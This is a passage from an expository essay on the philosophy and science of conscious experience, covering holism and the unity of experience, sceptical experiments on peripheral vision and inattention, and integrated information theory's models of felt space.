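This supports weak holism. A strong holist could add that the leaning is part of what the person hears, and that no note could lean in this way without a key. That may be true, but many tunes in B flat major could give the note the same quality, so the quality depends on a suitable setting and not on that particular tune. The person can also hum the A they heard alone and recognise it as the same pitch in the tune. A strong holist can reply that the two pitches, as experienced, are only similar, but the example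 gives no reason to prefer this description.

Melodies also have a feature that their individual notes lack. In 1890 the philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels pointed out that people still recognise a melody in a different key, even though the notes have changed. If the original notes have frequencies $f_1, f_2, \ldots, f_n$, changing the key multiplies each of them by the same number $c$. The ratio between neighbouring notes stays the same:

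$$\frac{c f_{i+1}}{c f_i} = \frac{f_{i+1}}{f_i}$$

So a melody isn't just a collection of particular notes. But the relations between the notes stay the same, and an atomist can accept that relations matter as well as parts.

### How one moment joins the next

Bayne and Chalmers set aside unity over time, but nobody can hear a melody in an instant. James observed that a succession of feelings is not the same as a feeling of succession. Someone who forgot each note as soon as they heard it would never hear the melody. Many philosophers therefore think that people experience a short stretch of time as present. This stretch is often called the *specious present* or felt present, and estimates of its length vary from less than a second to several seconds.

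Suppose the felt present is just long enough for two notes, and a listener hears F, G and A in turn. On the *overlap account*, which Dainton defends, the listener has an experience of F followed by G, then an experience of G followed by A. These two experiences share a part, because the listener hears G only once. F is co-conscious with G, and G with A, but F is not co-conscious with A. A stream of consciousness is a long chain of such overlaps, so it has the pattern Hurley called partial unity, spread over time, and no total state includes the whole stream.

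On the *retention account*, which comes from Edmund Husserl, each moment of experience includes an awareness of what has just happened and what is about to happen. When A sounds, the person hears it as present, has a *retention* of G as just past and of F as slightly further in the past, and anticipates what comes next. If retentions were faint sounds, the person would hear a chord, so they must be something else. If Husserl is right, the person can experience a succession because of what they experience at one moment, so explaining unity at a time would explain much of unity over time.

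On the retention account, hearing G and later retaining it are two different experiences, so it isn't obvious why these moments form one stream rather than a series of separate experiences whose contents happen to match. On the overlap account, they form one stream because neighbouring stretches share an experience. But this account also implies that the experience of F followed by G is not complete at any instant. We therefore have to define the phenomenal field over a short stretch of time, and neighbouring fields will partly coincide.

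This is awkward for strong holism. If hearing G belongs to two different felt presents, its existence can't depend on belonging to just one of them. A strong holist could prefer the retention account. They could also treat the entire stream as the whole, but then the experience of G might depend on something the person hears hours later.

In the melody example, the tune might establish its key twenty seconds before the A sounds, which is longer than most estimates of the felt present. The earlier notes still affect how the A sounds, but perhaps through traces in the listener's memory. If so, how it sounds doesn't depend only on the other parts of the listener's current experience.

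### A hierarchy of wholes or a single field

Wiese offers an alternative to strong holism. People usually expect phenomenal unity to make a difference to what experience is like (*phenomenality*) and to apply to everything a person experiences (*globality*). Wiese argues that explaining unity by a single total state satisfies globality but not phenomenality. He doubts that any plausible description of ordinary experience can satisfy both, so he relaxes globality.

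Wiese thinks people experience many wholes at once, some inside others and some stronger than others. A group of objects is experienced as a weaker whole than each object in it. In the field, the cloud and the grass below it form a weaker whole than the cloud does alone. The sounds of the tractor's engine form another whole because their beat is regular. Wiese thinks people experience these wholes because they experience regularities that connect things, and he develops this idea into a computational model.

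This fits the examples better than strong holism does. The notes of a melody depend on one another much more than on the tractor, and Gurwitsch's distinction between theme and margin suggests the same thing. But someone could object that Wiese has changed the subject, since the person still seems to experience the sky and the tractor together even though they don't form a group. Wiese suggests that people may experience the world and themselves as connected to everything else they experience, which could explain this.

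A defender of the total state could also say that global unity affects experience, but that people can't notice it because they have never been without it. This is possible, but if nobody can notice global unity, introspection gives us much less reason to believe in it.

Wiese thinks that philosophical reflection can tell us which descriptions of unity are coherent, but that we need science to find out which of them are true of human brains. Miyahara and Witkowski disagree, and think we should find out what unified experience is like mainly by examining experience itself. But those who examine it have reached conflicting conclusions, so other evidence would help.

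In the preprint *Reframing Qualia*, Riss (2026) defends a holistic view on which the qualities people pick out in experience are differences within a single field. When someone walks away into fog, their outline fades, and it becomes unclear which features belong to them and which to their surroundings. A white wall may have no distinct parts for a person until they notice a badly filled drill hole. Riss compares such features to waves, which can't exist apart from the sea. He thinks people arrive at a quality such as redness by *abstraction*, picking out a fairly stable difference and ignoring the field around it.

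The strong holist can therefore reply that the "same" lightness of the grey squares, or the "same" pitch of the A, is an abstraction from two experiences that have no part in common. But an atomist can describe these cases just as well by saying that the two experiences share a quality.

Riss also argues that if experience consisted of independent parts, people could in principle combine the results of different abstractions without losing anything. He thinks they can't do this with first-person descriptions of experience and scientific descriptions of what it does, and concludes that experience must be a holistic field. To explain abstraction, he describes two teachers counting the students at a school, one counting everyone who has enrolled and the other everyone who comes to class. The example seems to undermine his argument. The students are separate people, and a full register would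 give both totals, but nobody could reconstruct the register from the totals alone. So abstractions can lose information even when the thing they describe consists of independent parts.

### Which kind of holism would trouble a computational theory

Weak holism is easy to reproduce in a program. Suppose a row of patches has brightnesses $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$, and a program calculates the apparent lightness of each patch by subtracting a fraction of the average brightness of its neighbours:

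$$L_i = x_i - 0.2 \times \frac{x_{i-1} + x_{i+1}}{2}$$

A grey patch with brightness 50 gets a lightness of 50 between two black patches with brightness 0, but only 30 between two white patches with brightness 100. A patch with brightness 70 between the white patches gets a lightness of 50, the same as the first patch between the black ones. This calculation is much too simple to be a theory of vision, but it shows that a computation can easily make one part depend on others.

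Parts of a computation can also depend on the whole, which makes strong holism less of a problem for computational accounts. When someone adds 27 and 35 on paper, they carry a 1. Writing the same mark on a shopping list wouldn't count as carrying, because carrying is a step in a procedure. Functionalists often define mental states by their relations to other states, so they can accept that an experience couldn't exist outside a larger system. Riss himself thinks the important question about artificial systems is whether they have the organisation that a phenomenal field requires. He also rejects a thought experiment in which someone's experience gradually fades, without any loss of ability, as technical components replace their neurons. He thinks the loss of experienced differences would eventually stop the person from telling things apart.

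A necessary total state would be a problem for *some* computational theories. Suppose that, on one theory, a perception is conscious whenever the system has a thought about it. The system could have one thought about the sky and another about the tractor, without having any thought about both. The theory would give no reason to expect an experience of the two together. A theorist could fix this by requiring a thought about both. Wiese's view would also help, since he thinks that people have joint access to any two things they experience as unified, and a program can provide joint access.

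Holism would cause the most trouble for computational theories if it claimed that nothing about the parts of an experience and their relations explains the whole field. The overall state of an ordinary digital computer depends on the states of its components and how they affect one another, so if no arrangement of components could explain a phenomenal field, no such computer could have one just by running the right program. But colour contrast, Kanizsa figures and melodies don't support this form of holism, because they show at most that the parts of an experience depend on one another. Even if it were true, it would threaten computational theories only if whatever is basic in an experience must also be basic in the physical system that produces it, and an argument for holism about experience doesn't establish that.

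## The case that introspection overstates openness and unity

The arguments for extendedness, openness and unity have relied mostly on what people find when they attend to their own experience. Sceptics think people are often wrong about what their experience is like. They could mean that the experience of the person in the field has less detail than it seems to, that it isn't spread out, or that it isn't unified. Nearly all the experiments that sceptics cite are about detail, and they provide little evidence for the other two claims. An experience with little detail could still be spread out, just as a blurred photograph of the sky can be as wide as a sharp one.

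### Not representing an edge

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett suggested looking straight ahead while slowly moving an unknown playing card in from the side. People have to bring the card surprisingly close to the centre before they can identify it. *Deflating inflation*, a paper on what people's decisions about peripheral vision reveal about how that vision seems to them, lists this among the limits that make the apparent richness of vision puzzling.

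Dennett also imagined someone walking into a room whose wallpaper repeats the same portrait of Marilyn Monroe hundreds of times. They see almost at once that there are hundreds of identical Marilyns, although their eyes can resolve only a few at a time. Dennett thought the brain identifies a few, detects no sign that the rest are different, and represents only *that* they are all the same, without filling in the details of the others.

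Dennett treated the *blind spot* in the same way. Each eye has a small area with no receptors, where the optic nerve leaves, but people don't notice a hole in what they see. One explanation is that the brain *fills in* the hole with the surrounding colour or pattern. Dennett replied that the brain would need to do this only if some later process required a complete picture. If no process relies on signals from the blind spot, none will register that they are missing, so the brain can lack information about that area without representing it as empty.

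This is a good explanation of openness. The brain could produce it just by failing to represent a limit, without having to represent an endless field. That could also be why the patients with retinitis pigmentosa denied that their tiny visual fields were restricted. The argument works much less well for extendedness. The smell of vanilla has no felt edge either, but it doesn't seem spread out the way the sky does, so a missing edge isn't enough to explain why the sky seems wide.

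### No single place or time

In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne discussed an illusion in which a red spot flashes and, a fraction of a second later, a green spot flashes nearby. People report a single spot that moves across and turns green on the way. But the brain has no information about the green spot until it flashes, so it can't have represented the change of colour before then.

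Two explanations seem possible. The brain might delay the experience until it has worked out the movement, so that the person really experiences a spot changing colour. Or the person might experience a red spot and then a green one, and the brain then replaces the memory with a false one. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that there is no fact about which of these happens. The person would give the same report in either case. A scientist with a complete record of the brain would know when each process represented each colour, but would find no further event at which the colours became conscious.

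They therefore rejected the idea that everything comes together at one place in the brain, or at one moment in its processing, for the person to experience. In their *multiple drafts* model, processes in different parts of the brain detect colour, shape and movement at slightly different times and keep revising the results. What the person remembers or reports depends partly on when a question or something else prompts them.

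If this is right, people can't explain unity by saying that the sky and the tractor arrive at the same place. But Bayne and Chalmers define phenomenal unity without mentioning a place, so scattered processes could in principle produce a unified experience. The bigger problem for unity is the idea that nothing settles what a person is conscious of until something prompts them. If so, there might be no fact about whether they experienced the sky and the tractor together before they wondered about it.

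The illusion is weak evidence for such a general claim because it involves only fractions of a second. There can still be facts about longer periods, just as there is usually a fact about whether a party was going on at midnight even though nobody can say exactly which second it began.

### Detail that can be looked up

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë explained apparent detail differently in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). They held that seeing is a way of exploring the world, using practical knowledge of how sensory input changes when one moves. The grass at the bottom of the person's view is blurred, but the person can see the individual blades by moving their eyes. Checking whether any part of the scene is detailed means looking at it, so they always find detail there, even if very little of the scene is in their mind at any moment.

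This is often called the *grand illusion* view, but Noë later denied that ordinary people are under an illusion. He thought they rightly believe that the detail is out there for them to look at, and don't usually believe that they have the whole scene in mind at once.

Cavedon-Taylor explains the felt limit of sight in a similar way. The ability to look things up explains unity less well. The person can look at the sky and then listen for the tractor, but checking each in turn isn't the same as experiencing them together.

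### Explaining the judgement

*Illusionism*, which the philosopher Keith Frankish defended in a 2016 paper, is a more radical view. Illusionists think that experiences only seem to have phenomenal properties. They would explain why the person *judges* that the sky has no edge and that everything is present together, without also explaining an open and unified field.

Haun and Tononi object that the illusion would still feel extended. Illusionists reply that this treats "seeming" as another kind of feeling. They think that for something to seem a certain way is just for the brain to represent it that way, perhaps wrongly. But they still have to explain why the brain represents experience this way rather than another. Dennett's account of the missing edge begins to explain this. They could treat unity similarly, suggesting that a brain that doesn't track divisions among its own states will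 report that there aren't any.

Illusionism is hard to test by asking people what they see. Mistakes about peripheral detail show that people can be wrong about what they experience, but illusionists claim that people are wrong about what kind of thing experience is. Someone could be very bad at judging how much colour they see and still be right that they see some.

### Swapped heads and missing colour

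*Change blindness* is the failure to notice large changes to a scene. Tim Bayne's *Motivating the Unity Thesis* describes an experiment in which John Grimes (1996) showed people a picture of two cowboys on a bench and swapped the cowboys' heads while the viewer's eyes were jumping between points. Over half the viewers missed the swap, even though Grimes had told them to expect changes.

To notice the swap, though, viewers had to remember the earlier heads and compare them with the new ones. Those who missed it might have seen both pairs clearly but failed to compare them. Ward (2018), in *Downgraded phenomenology*, argues that such failures to notice are strong evidence against rich awareness once researchers have ruled out failures of memory and comparison.

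Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, came closer to doing this. They put 160 people in virtual-reality headsets and let them look around scenes such as a symphony rehearsal. On the last of five trials, the scene was in full colour for 7 seconds, then the colour away from the viewer's gaze faded over 5 seconds. For the final 8 seconds, everything beyond a certain distance from the viewer's gaze was grey. Colours inside that limit were also partly faded, except within 4° of the gaze.

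| Everything grey beyond | People who did not notice (40 per group) |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

The researchers counted people as not noticing only if they said no to four increasingly specific questions and, after seeing the effect again, confirmed that they had missed it. Everyone could see the grey easily once the researchers pointed it out. Cone cells, which detect colour, are fairly common in the outer retina, so the eye's structure doesn't explain the result. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the grey. They detected it about half the time when it began around 37.5° from their gaze, near the sides of the display at 45°.

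People can notice that a scene is grey without comparing it with anything, so the cowboy objection has less force here. But at least three explanations remain. People may have experienced little colour in the periphery to begin with. They may have experienced it and not noticed as it gradually faded. Or their brains may have kept supplying colour, so that they experienced a grey scene as colourful. Only the first implies that ordinary experience has less colour than it seems to. Cohen and colleagues accept that they can't logically exclude failures of memory or access, though they think it would be surprising if people saw most of their world turn grey and immediately forgot it.

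Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, tested whether memory supplies the missing colour. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Before turning their heads towards one of these scenes, six saw a neighbouring view of it and the other six saw plain grey. The scene they turned to had colour only in the middle. The group that saw the neighbouring view reported the loss of colour on 33% of trials, and the other group never reported it.

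Zivsak and colleagues suggest that memory fills in colour and also affects what people notice when their expectations fail. If memory only filled in the colour, we might expect the reminder to make people notice less. But the test came on the final trial, so 33% presumably means two people out of six, which is too few to support a strong conclusion.

The colour experiments are about detail. Nobody in them reported that the scene had shrunk or lost its spread, and the grey parts were still to the left and right, above and below. The experiments didn't test whether people experienced sights and sounds together.

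### Clear experiences of the wrong thing

In other experiments, people report plenty of peripheral detail that doesn't match what is in front of them. Otten, Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *The Uniformity Illusion*, showed people screens with one pattern in the centre and a different one around it. After people stared at the centre for a few seconds, the outer pattern often seemed to change to match it. The illusion occurred for shape, orientation, brightness, shade, motion, letters and the regularity of a pattern. Each experiment had 8 to 12 participants, who reported a uniform screen on 33% to 96% of trials, depending on the display.

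People might have clicked "uniform" without seeing anything change. The researchers therefore ran an eighth experiment in which nine people looked at a screen of letters for 6 seconds, reported whether the outer letters were mixed or all Xs, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The most relevant results were:

| Outer letters | Central letters | Reported mixed outer letters | Average confidence |
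|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | 98.9% | 3.50 |
| Mixed | All X | 18.6% | 2.55 |
| All X | Mixed | 63.2% | 2.52 |
| All X | All X | 20.0% | 2.37 |

When the centre letters were Xs, people usually reported Xs around the outside too, even if the outer letters were mixed. They weren't very confident, but they were no more confident when the outer letters really were Xs.

Otten and colleagues couldn't tell whether the brain actively fills in the periphery or the differences just fade and people assume everything matches, as Dennett would suggest. They observed that the illusory pattern persists for a while after the centre changes, which slightly favours active filling in. Either way, the experiment shows that people can be wrong about what is in the periphery. It is poor evidence that they experience *little* there, because they may have experienced a whole screen of Xs. It also doesn't support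 the claim that experience lacks extent, because in the illusion a pattern seems to spread.

In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) showed people two striped discs, one on each side, and asked which had unbroken stripes. Sometimes one disc had a small patch in the middle with stripes running the other way. Special glasses showed each disc to only one eye, so the researchers could place the middle of a disc in that eye's blind spot. A patch there was invisible, so the stripes looked continuous.

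When one disc had a visible patch, the 24 participants in the first experiment chose the other disc 98.8% of the time. In the key trials, both discs looked unbroken but only one covered a blind spot. Only that disc could be hiding a patch, so the other was the safer choice, yet people preferred the disc at the blind spot by about 15%. When the researchers asked another group to choose the disc *with* a patch, the preference reversed, so people weren't just drawn to that side. A general preference for the outer side of each eye's view explained only part of the effect.

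This seems to count against Dennett, because it is unclear why people would prefer the disc in the blind spot if the brain merely ignores that area, but one explanation that Ehinger and colleagues tentatively offer is close to his view. Perhaps the brain predicts continuous stripes in both places and checks the prediction against noisy signals from the eye. No signals come from the blind spot, so nothing there counts against the prediction. This is like concluding that all the Marilyns are identical because none has turned out to be different, except that the brain does predict what is in the missing area.

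### People who said they saw nothing

In *inattentional blindness*, people who are busy with a task fail to report something obvious, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. Many researchers have concluded that people don't experience what they don't attend to. If so, the person watching the cloud might not hear the tractor at all until they think about it, and their experience would have far fewer parts to unify.

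*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports five experiments, with over 25,000 people, that count against this. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked them to guess which side it was on. Of these 107 people, 63.6% were right, compared with 50% expected by chance.

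In a larger experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group. In another experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for 5 seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Those who denied noticing the shape did slightly better than chance on its colour and form, but not on which side it had been on.

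The researchers also asked people whether they had noticed anything when there was nothing extra to notice. This let them separate *sensitivity*, how well people can tell the two situations apart, from *bias*, how readily they say yes. Let $H$ be the proportion who say yes when something is there, $F$ the proportion who say yes when nothing is there, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Then:

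$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

In the experiment with the moving shape, $H$ was 0.71 and $F$ was 0.073, so sensitivity $d'$ was about 2.0 and bias $c$ was 0.45. A positive $c$ means people lean towards saying no. On this model, equally sensitive people with no bias would have said yes about 84% of the time when the shape was there, so 16% would have counted as blind to it instead of 29%.

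The same worry applies to the colour experiment. Its four questions were yes-or-no questions, and people who had said no once may not have wanted to contradict themselves. The 83% figure could therefore be too high, though bias is unlikely to explain why people were astonished when they saw what they had missed.

But 63.6% isn't far above the 50% expected by chance. If each person either knew where the line was or guessed, only about 27% would have known, because $0.27 + 0.73 \times 0.5 \approx 0.64$. The researchers prefer to think that awareness comes in degrees, and that inattention weakens it without removing it. They accept that unconscious processing could have guided the answers, but they think that people who make deliberate judgements about an object normally perceive it consciously to some degree. Even on their interpretation, people experience unattended things in less detail,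 so the sceptics are partly right.

### What brief reports leave out

In *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?*, Haun, Tononi and colleagues (2017) argue that the supposed poverty of experience is itself an illusion. They argue that experimenters have to go beyond questions with two possible answers, because each answer conveys at most one bit of information, however much the person saw.

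Tsuchiya, Walter and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing a Massive-Report Paradigm to Reveal the Richness of Consciousness*, tried to get people to report more of their experience. They showed photographs for 133 milliseconds and asked over 640 questions about each. Each question presented a word that might or might not describe something in the picture. By their measure, people could express at least 35 times more of their experience than in traditional tasks.

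However, people can report a lot about a picture without having experienced each thing in it separately. Someone who glimpses a beach can accept "sand" and reject "printer" because they know what beaches are like. The result shows that people get much more information from a glance than a few remembered letters suggest, but not how much of that information was in the experience.

*An embarrassment of richnesses* defends the more modest claim that change blindness and inattentional blindness are consistent with experience being as rich as people say, and that what people say is some evidence that it is. This seems right about change blindness. The claim is harder to defend for peripheral colour, because if someone could lose most of their colour experience without noticing, their reports would be poor evidence of how much they had.

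In *What Modern Vision Science Reveals About the Awareness Puzzle*, Rosenholtz (2017) proposes a single explanation for both the richness and the failures. She suggests that the visual system encodes *summary statistics*, such as the mix of colours and line directions in a region, and that people are also limited in the decisions they can make with this information. So the person in the field can see grass at the edge of their view without having information about each blade. Dennett has moved towards a similar view. In *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, he, Michael Cohen and Nancy Kanwisher asked how the impression of a detailed world fits with evidence that people take in little, and they answered partly by appealing to summaries of groups and scenes.

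Summaries would explain why experience has less detail than people suppose, but they make it harder to deny that experience has spatial extent. A summary of the lower part of the scene has to be linked to that part, so the visual system still has to relate regions to one another even if it records very little about what is in them.

### Whether introspection can show that experience is unified

Bayne examines what introspection can establish about unity. He thinks its reliability, like that of eyesight, depends on the case, so we shouldn't ask whether it is reliable in general. People can easily see the colour of a nearby telephone box on a sunny day, but may not identify a small animal running past in the dark. Similarly, someone could be wrong about how much they experience and still be right that they experience it all together.

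He also doubts that introspection clearly supports richness. His own experience seems to consist of a few things in focus, surrounded by vague feelings and stray thoughts. He points out that experiments on detail usually test one sense at a time, and often require people to count or track things as well as experience them.

A sceptic might say that people mistake the unity of the world for unity in their experience. Bayne replies that however fragmentary someone's view of the world is, it always falls within a single overall experience. But the sceptic doubts precisely this, so Bayne's reply mostly repeats the judgement in question.

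George Sperling's letter experiments pose another potential problem for unity. His viewers couldn't introspect on all their experiences of the letters at once, so perhaps those experiences weren't unified. Bayne thinks a better explanation is that the combined experience was too big to introspect on. If people failed to report two experiences together even though they could report more complex things, that would suggest disunity, but he knows of no such case.

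Susan Hurley raised a more fundamental objection. She imagines one person with a single stream of consciousness that contains the sky and the tractor, and another with two separate streams that each contain both. Both people would judge that their experience is unified, but only the first would be right. Bayne replies that this requires exact duplicates, and he doubts that one person can have two experiences at once that are exactly alike. He thinks a person whose streams had different contents would have an introspective reason to deny that their experience was unified.

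That last step is doubtful. Suppose one stream contained the sky and the tractor, and the other contained the tractor and hunger. The person would need access to both the sky and the hunger to notice that they were separate, and neither stream provides that. Each stream would seem complete, for the same reason that people don't notice their blind spot.

Even if introspection is accurate while it lasts, it may create the unity it finds. Someone who opens a refrigerator to see whether the light is on will always find it on. Similarly, the experiences of the sky and the tractor might be unified only when the person asks whether they are. Bayne says we should take this possibility seriously only if we have a reason to think introspection produces unity, and he suspects it doesn't. He thinks introspection probably evolved later than the mechanisms that make animals aware of their bodies and surroundings,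 and that these older mechanisms already unify experience.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's model may supply the missing reason, since it implies that questioning someone partly determines what they experienced. But it doesn't follow that questioning *joins* experiences, and the model is at least as controversial as the claim it would undermine, that experience is unified.

Bayne is more worried that unity might depend on something that usually accompanies introspection, such as working memory or the ability to think about oneself. Unity would then be most likely to break down in delirium, some dreams and severe mental illness, when people are also least able to examine their experience. He suspects that unity needs little of either ability, but admits that this is only a hunch. He therefore treats unity as a default assumption that becomes less secure the further someone is from ordinary waking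 life.

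## Integrated information theory: felt space as a structure of causes and effects

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised, starts from a few claims about experience that its supporters think nobody could get wrong. Tononi and his colleagues ask what a physical system would have to be like for those claims to be true of it, and they have used the answer to try to explain why the sky looks spread out.

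### Five axioms and an identity

In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) start from the fact that experience exists, then list five properties they think every conceivable experience has. They call these properties *axioms* and pair each with a *postulate*, a requirement on the physical system that supports the experience.

| Axiom | What it means for the person in the field | What it requires of the physical system |
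|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for them, not for someone watching | It must make a difference to itself |
| Information | It is this particular experience | It must pick out a particular earlier state and later state of itself |
| Integration | It is one whole, not a left half and a right half had separately | It must do this as a whole, in a way that does not reduce to separate parts |
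| Exclusion | It contains what it contains, no less and no more | It must do this as one definite set of units, no fewer and no more |
| Composition | It has parts, such as the cloud and the noise of the tractor, which relate to one another in particular ways | Its subsets must have causes and effects that can overlap |

The "units" might be neurons, and an experimenter could check whether they make a difference by switching some on or off and observing the others.

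The axiom of integration is weaker than it looks, because it leaves open whether one person could have two experiences at once. Tononi and Boly ask the reader to imagine an experience with two independent parts, a flash and a bang, and expect the reader to imagine a single "flashbang" instead. They add that nobody can conceive of one experience whose left side belongs to them and whose right side belongs to someone else. That seems right, but it is a claim about a single experience. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) make this clear in *Integrated information theory*, where they gloss the axiom by saying that anyone who tries to imagine an experience that isn't unitary ends up imagining two unitary experiences. So someone who thinks that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness can accept the axiom.

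Exclusion is more controversial. Cerullo (2015) argues that it is unjustified, and Barrett and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the theory, accept that it isn't obvious from introspection. To illustrate exclusion, Tononi and Boly say that their visual experience has a border because it doesn't extend to the back of the head. This need not conflict with openness, since a field can be limited without the person experiencing an edge where it stops.

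The theory's central claim is that an experience is identical to the *cause-effect structure* of a *complex*. A complex is a set of units that satisfies the first four postulates. Its cause-effect structure consists of the causes and effects of every subset of those units, and how they overlap. Tononi and Boly hold that this structure alone accounts for every property of the experience. In the experience of the sky, each spot should correspond to the cause and effect of one subset of units, and each relation between spots to an overlap. The experience corresponds to everything the neurons can do to one another, rather than to the neurons themselves or their activity.

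### A row of eight units

Haun and Tononi tried this out on a computer model with eight units in a row, A to H, like the eight places on the strip of sky. Each unit is either on or off and receives signals from itself and its immediate neighbours. To work out what a unit will do next, count 1 if it is on now and add ¼ for each neighbour that is on. If the total is $x$, the unit will be on at the next step with probability

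$$p = \frac{x^5}{\tfrac{1}{4} + x^5}$$

A unit that is on therefore has an 80% chance of staying on even if both neighbours are off. A unit that is off has a 1 in 257 chance of coming on if one neighbour is on, and a 1 in 9 chance if both are. Haun and Tononi mainly analysed the row with every unit off, as in a dark sky.

They start by asking what a subset of units does jointly that its members don't do separately. For the pair CD, the calculation of its effect runs as follows:

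1. Hold C and D off, and treat the other units as equally likely to be on or off. C can then come on only because of B, and D only because of E. The probability that both stay off is 0.9961.
2. Cut the connections between C and D by replacing their signals to each other with random noise. Now either neighbour might bring C on, and the same goes for D. The probability that both stay off falls to 0.9414.
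3. Measure the difference that the cut makes: $0.9961 \times \log_2 (0.9961 / 0.9414) \approx 0.081$.
4. Try every other way of cutting the pair, and keep the cut that makes the *least* difference. This is the cut in step 2.
5. Try every other set of units that CD might affect, and keep the set with the *highest* value. The effect on C alone scores only 0.041, and no set scores more than 0.081. So the effect of CD is that C and D will both be off.

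The same procedure in reverse shows that the cause of CD is C and D both being off one step earlier. This cause has a value of 0.052. Haun and Tononi reason that a cause and effect together can be no more irreducible than the weaker of the two, so CD also has a value of 0.052. They call a subset with an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect a *distinction*.

A and D don't form a distinction, because no unit receives signals from both of them and a cut between them loses nothing. A and C do, because both send signals to B. The row has 255 subsets, and Haun and Tononi found that 133 of them specify distinctions. This number fits a simple rule, that a subset qualifies as long as it never skips two or more units in a row. Qualifying subsets that stretch over 1, 2, 3 and up to 8 places come in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 patterns, and each pattern can start in 8, 7, 6 and down to 1 positions:

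$$8(1) + 7(1) + 6(2) + 5(3) + 4(5) + 3(8) + 2(13) + 1(21) = 133$$

The strip of sky, however, had only 36 spots, because only unbroken runs of places counted. The extra distinctions come from subsets with gaps. BDE and CDF, for example, have their causes and effects over the same units as CDE. If every distinction corresponds to one spot, the person should experience at least three spots in the same place, but people find only one when they introspect. Haun and Tononi can reply that people can introspect only on coarse groups of spots, but then nobody can use introspection to check the match in detail.

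### How overlaps become spatial relations

Two distinctions have a *relation* if their causes or effects overlap and specify the same state for the shared units. The effect of BCD is that B, C and D will be off, and the effect of CDE is that C, D and E will be off. The overlap could be C, D or both. Haun and Tononi use cuts to test each possibility and find that CD is the most irreducible.

The relations described in the sky also hold among the distinctions. CDE overlaps itself, because its cause and its effect cover the same units. It includes the distinction DE, which it shares with DEF, and it fuses with DEF into the distinction CDEF.

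There are 7,976 relations between pairs of distinctions and hundreds of thousands among trios. Haun and Tononi count a distinction as *extended* if it has the right relations of connection, fusion and inclusion to others. They compared the row with a network that had the same number of units and connections but in a scrambled arrangement.

| | Row | Scrambled network |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctions | 133 | 153 |
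| Distinctions that do not overlap themselves | 0 | 18 |
| Extended distinctions | 117 | 0 |

Of the 117 distinctions, 81 extend to both larger and smaller ones, while 36 extend in only one direction. ABCDEFGH, for example, has nothing larger to extend to. The theory also explains openness this way, since the structure has nothing outside it and so has no boundary at its ends. The other 16 distinctions have causes and effects that cover a single unit.

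The comparison helps answer Gangloff's objection that any collection of things has a topology. The scrambled network has more distinctions than the row, yet none of them are related in the way spots are. But scrambling also made some connections negative, so when one unit turns on, another becomes less likely to turn on. The result doesn't show that the arrangement alone explains the difference.

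Haun and Tononi also modelled the appearance of a bright patch, with units C, D, E and F on. The same 133 subsets specify distinctions, but only 75 of them still count as extended. Haun and Tononi describe the structure as "still generally extended", though it has lost more than a third of its extended distinctions. The sky doesn't seem to lose a third of its spread when a bird flies into it. This mismatch may arise because the model is so small that the bright patch covers half the row. They also point out that the effect of a patch depends strongly on the rule for turning units on.

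The model has only one dimension, but Haun and Tononi also examined a few distinctions in a flat grid whose units each have six neighbours, and found the same kinds of relation. The felt body is harder to explain this way because it seems to have depth, while the cortex maps the body onto a sheet. The theory would lead us to expect a sheet of neighbouring units to produce a felt surface, not a filled volume. Other connections might supply the depth, but Haun and Tononi don't try to explain it, and they leave open whether felt space has two dimensions, three or something in between.

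They also omitted the last step of the theory's procedure, which is to calculate $\Phi$, the integrated information of the whole structure. They did so because they were interested in the quality of experience and not its quantity. But according to the theory, a system has an experience only if it is more irreducible than every system that overlaps with it. The model therefore shows what kind of structure the row has, but does not show that the row meets the theory's conditions for having an experience.

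### Two networks that do the same thing

Grasso and colleagues claimed that a row of units can qualify as a single entity. Their networks, a grid and a map, turn an eye towards a dot. In both, seven receptors send signals to seven middle units, which control four muscles. Each middle unit receives a strong signal from itself (1) and a weaker one from its receptor (0.4). In the grid, but not the map, it also receives a very weak signal (0.075) from each neighbour.

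The networks perform almost identically, although the extra connections make the grid's units turn on slightly faster and off slightly more slowly. A scientist could read the dot's position equally well from either middle layer.

Their cause-effect structures are completely different. The grid specifies 79 distinctions, the number that the rule about gaps gives for seven units. The map has no connections between its middle units, so cutting them apart makes no difference, and the map breaks into seven separate units with one distinction each. Grasso and colleagues conclude that the map can't experience space however well it performs. Tononi and Boly similarly think present-day computers could do everything people do without experiencing anything.

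The grid resembles areas of the visual cortex, whose neurons have many connections to their neighbours. The map resembles the *pretectal nuclei*, groups of neurons below the cortex that help control the eyes and have few such connections. Grasso and colleagues point out that damage to the visual cortex can remove part of a person's felt space, whereas damage to the pretectal nuclei affects visual experience only indirectly. This fits the theory, but the cortex also differs from the pretectal nuclei in many other ways, including its size and its links to memory and speech. Theories that give no role to connections between neighbouring neurons can therefore predict the same difference.

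Grasso and colleagues also imagine scrambling the connections from the receptors to the grid, then scrambling the connections to the muscles to compensate. The eye would follow a moving dot as well as before. But the dot would activate units scattered around the grid, so according to the theory it would seem to jump about at random.

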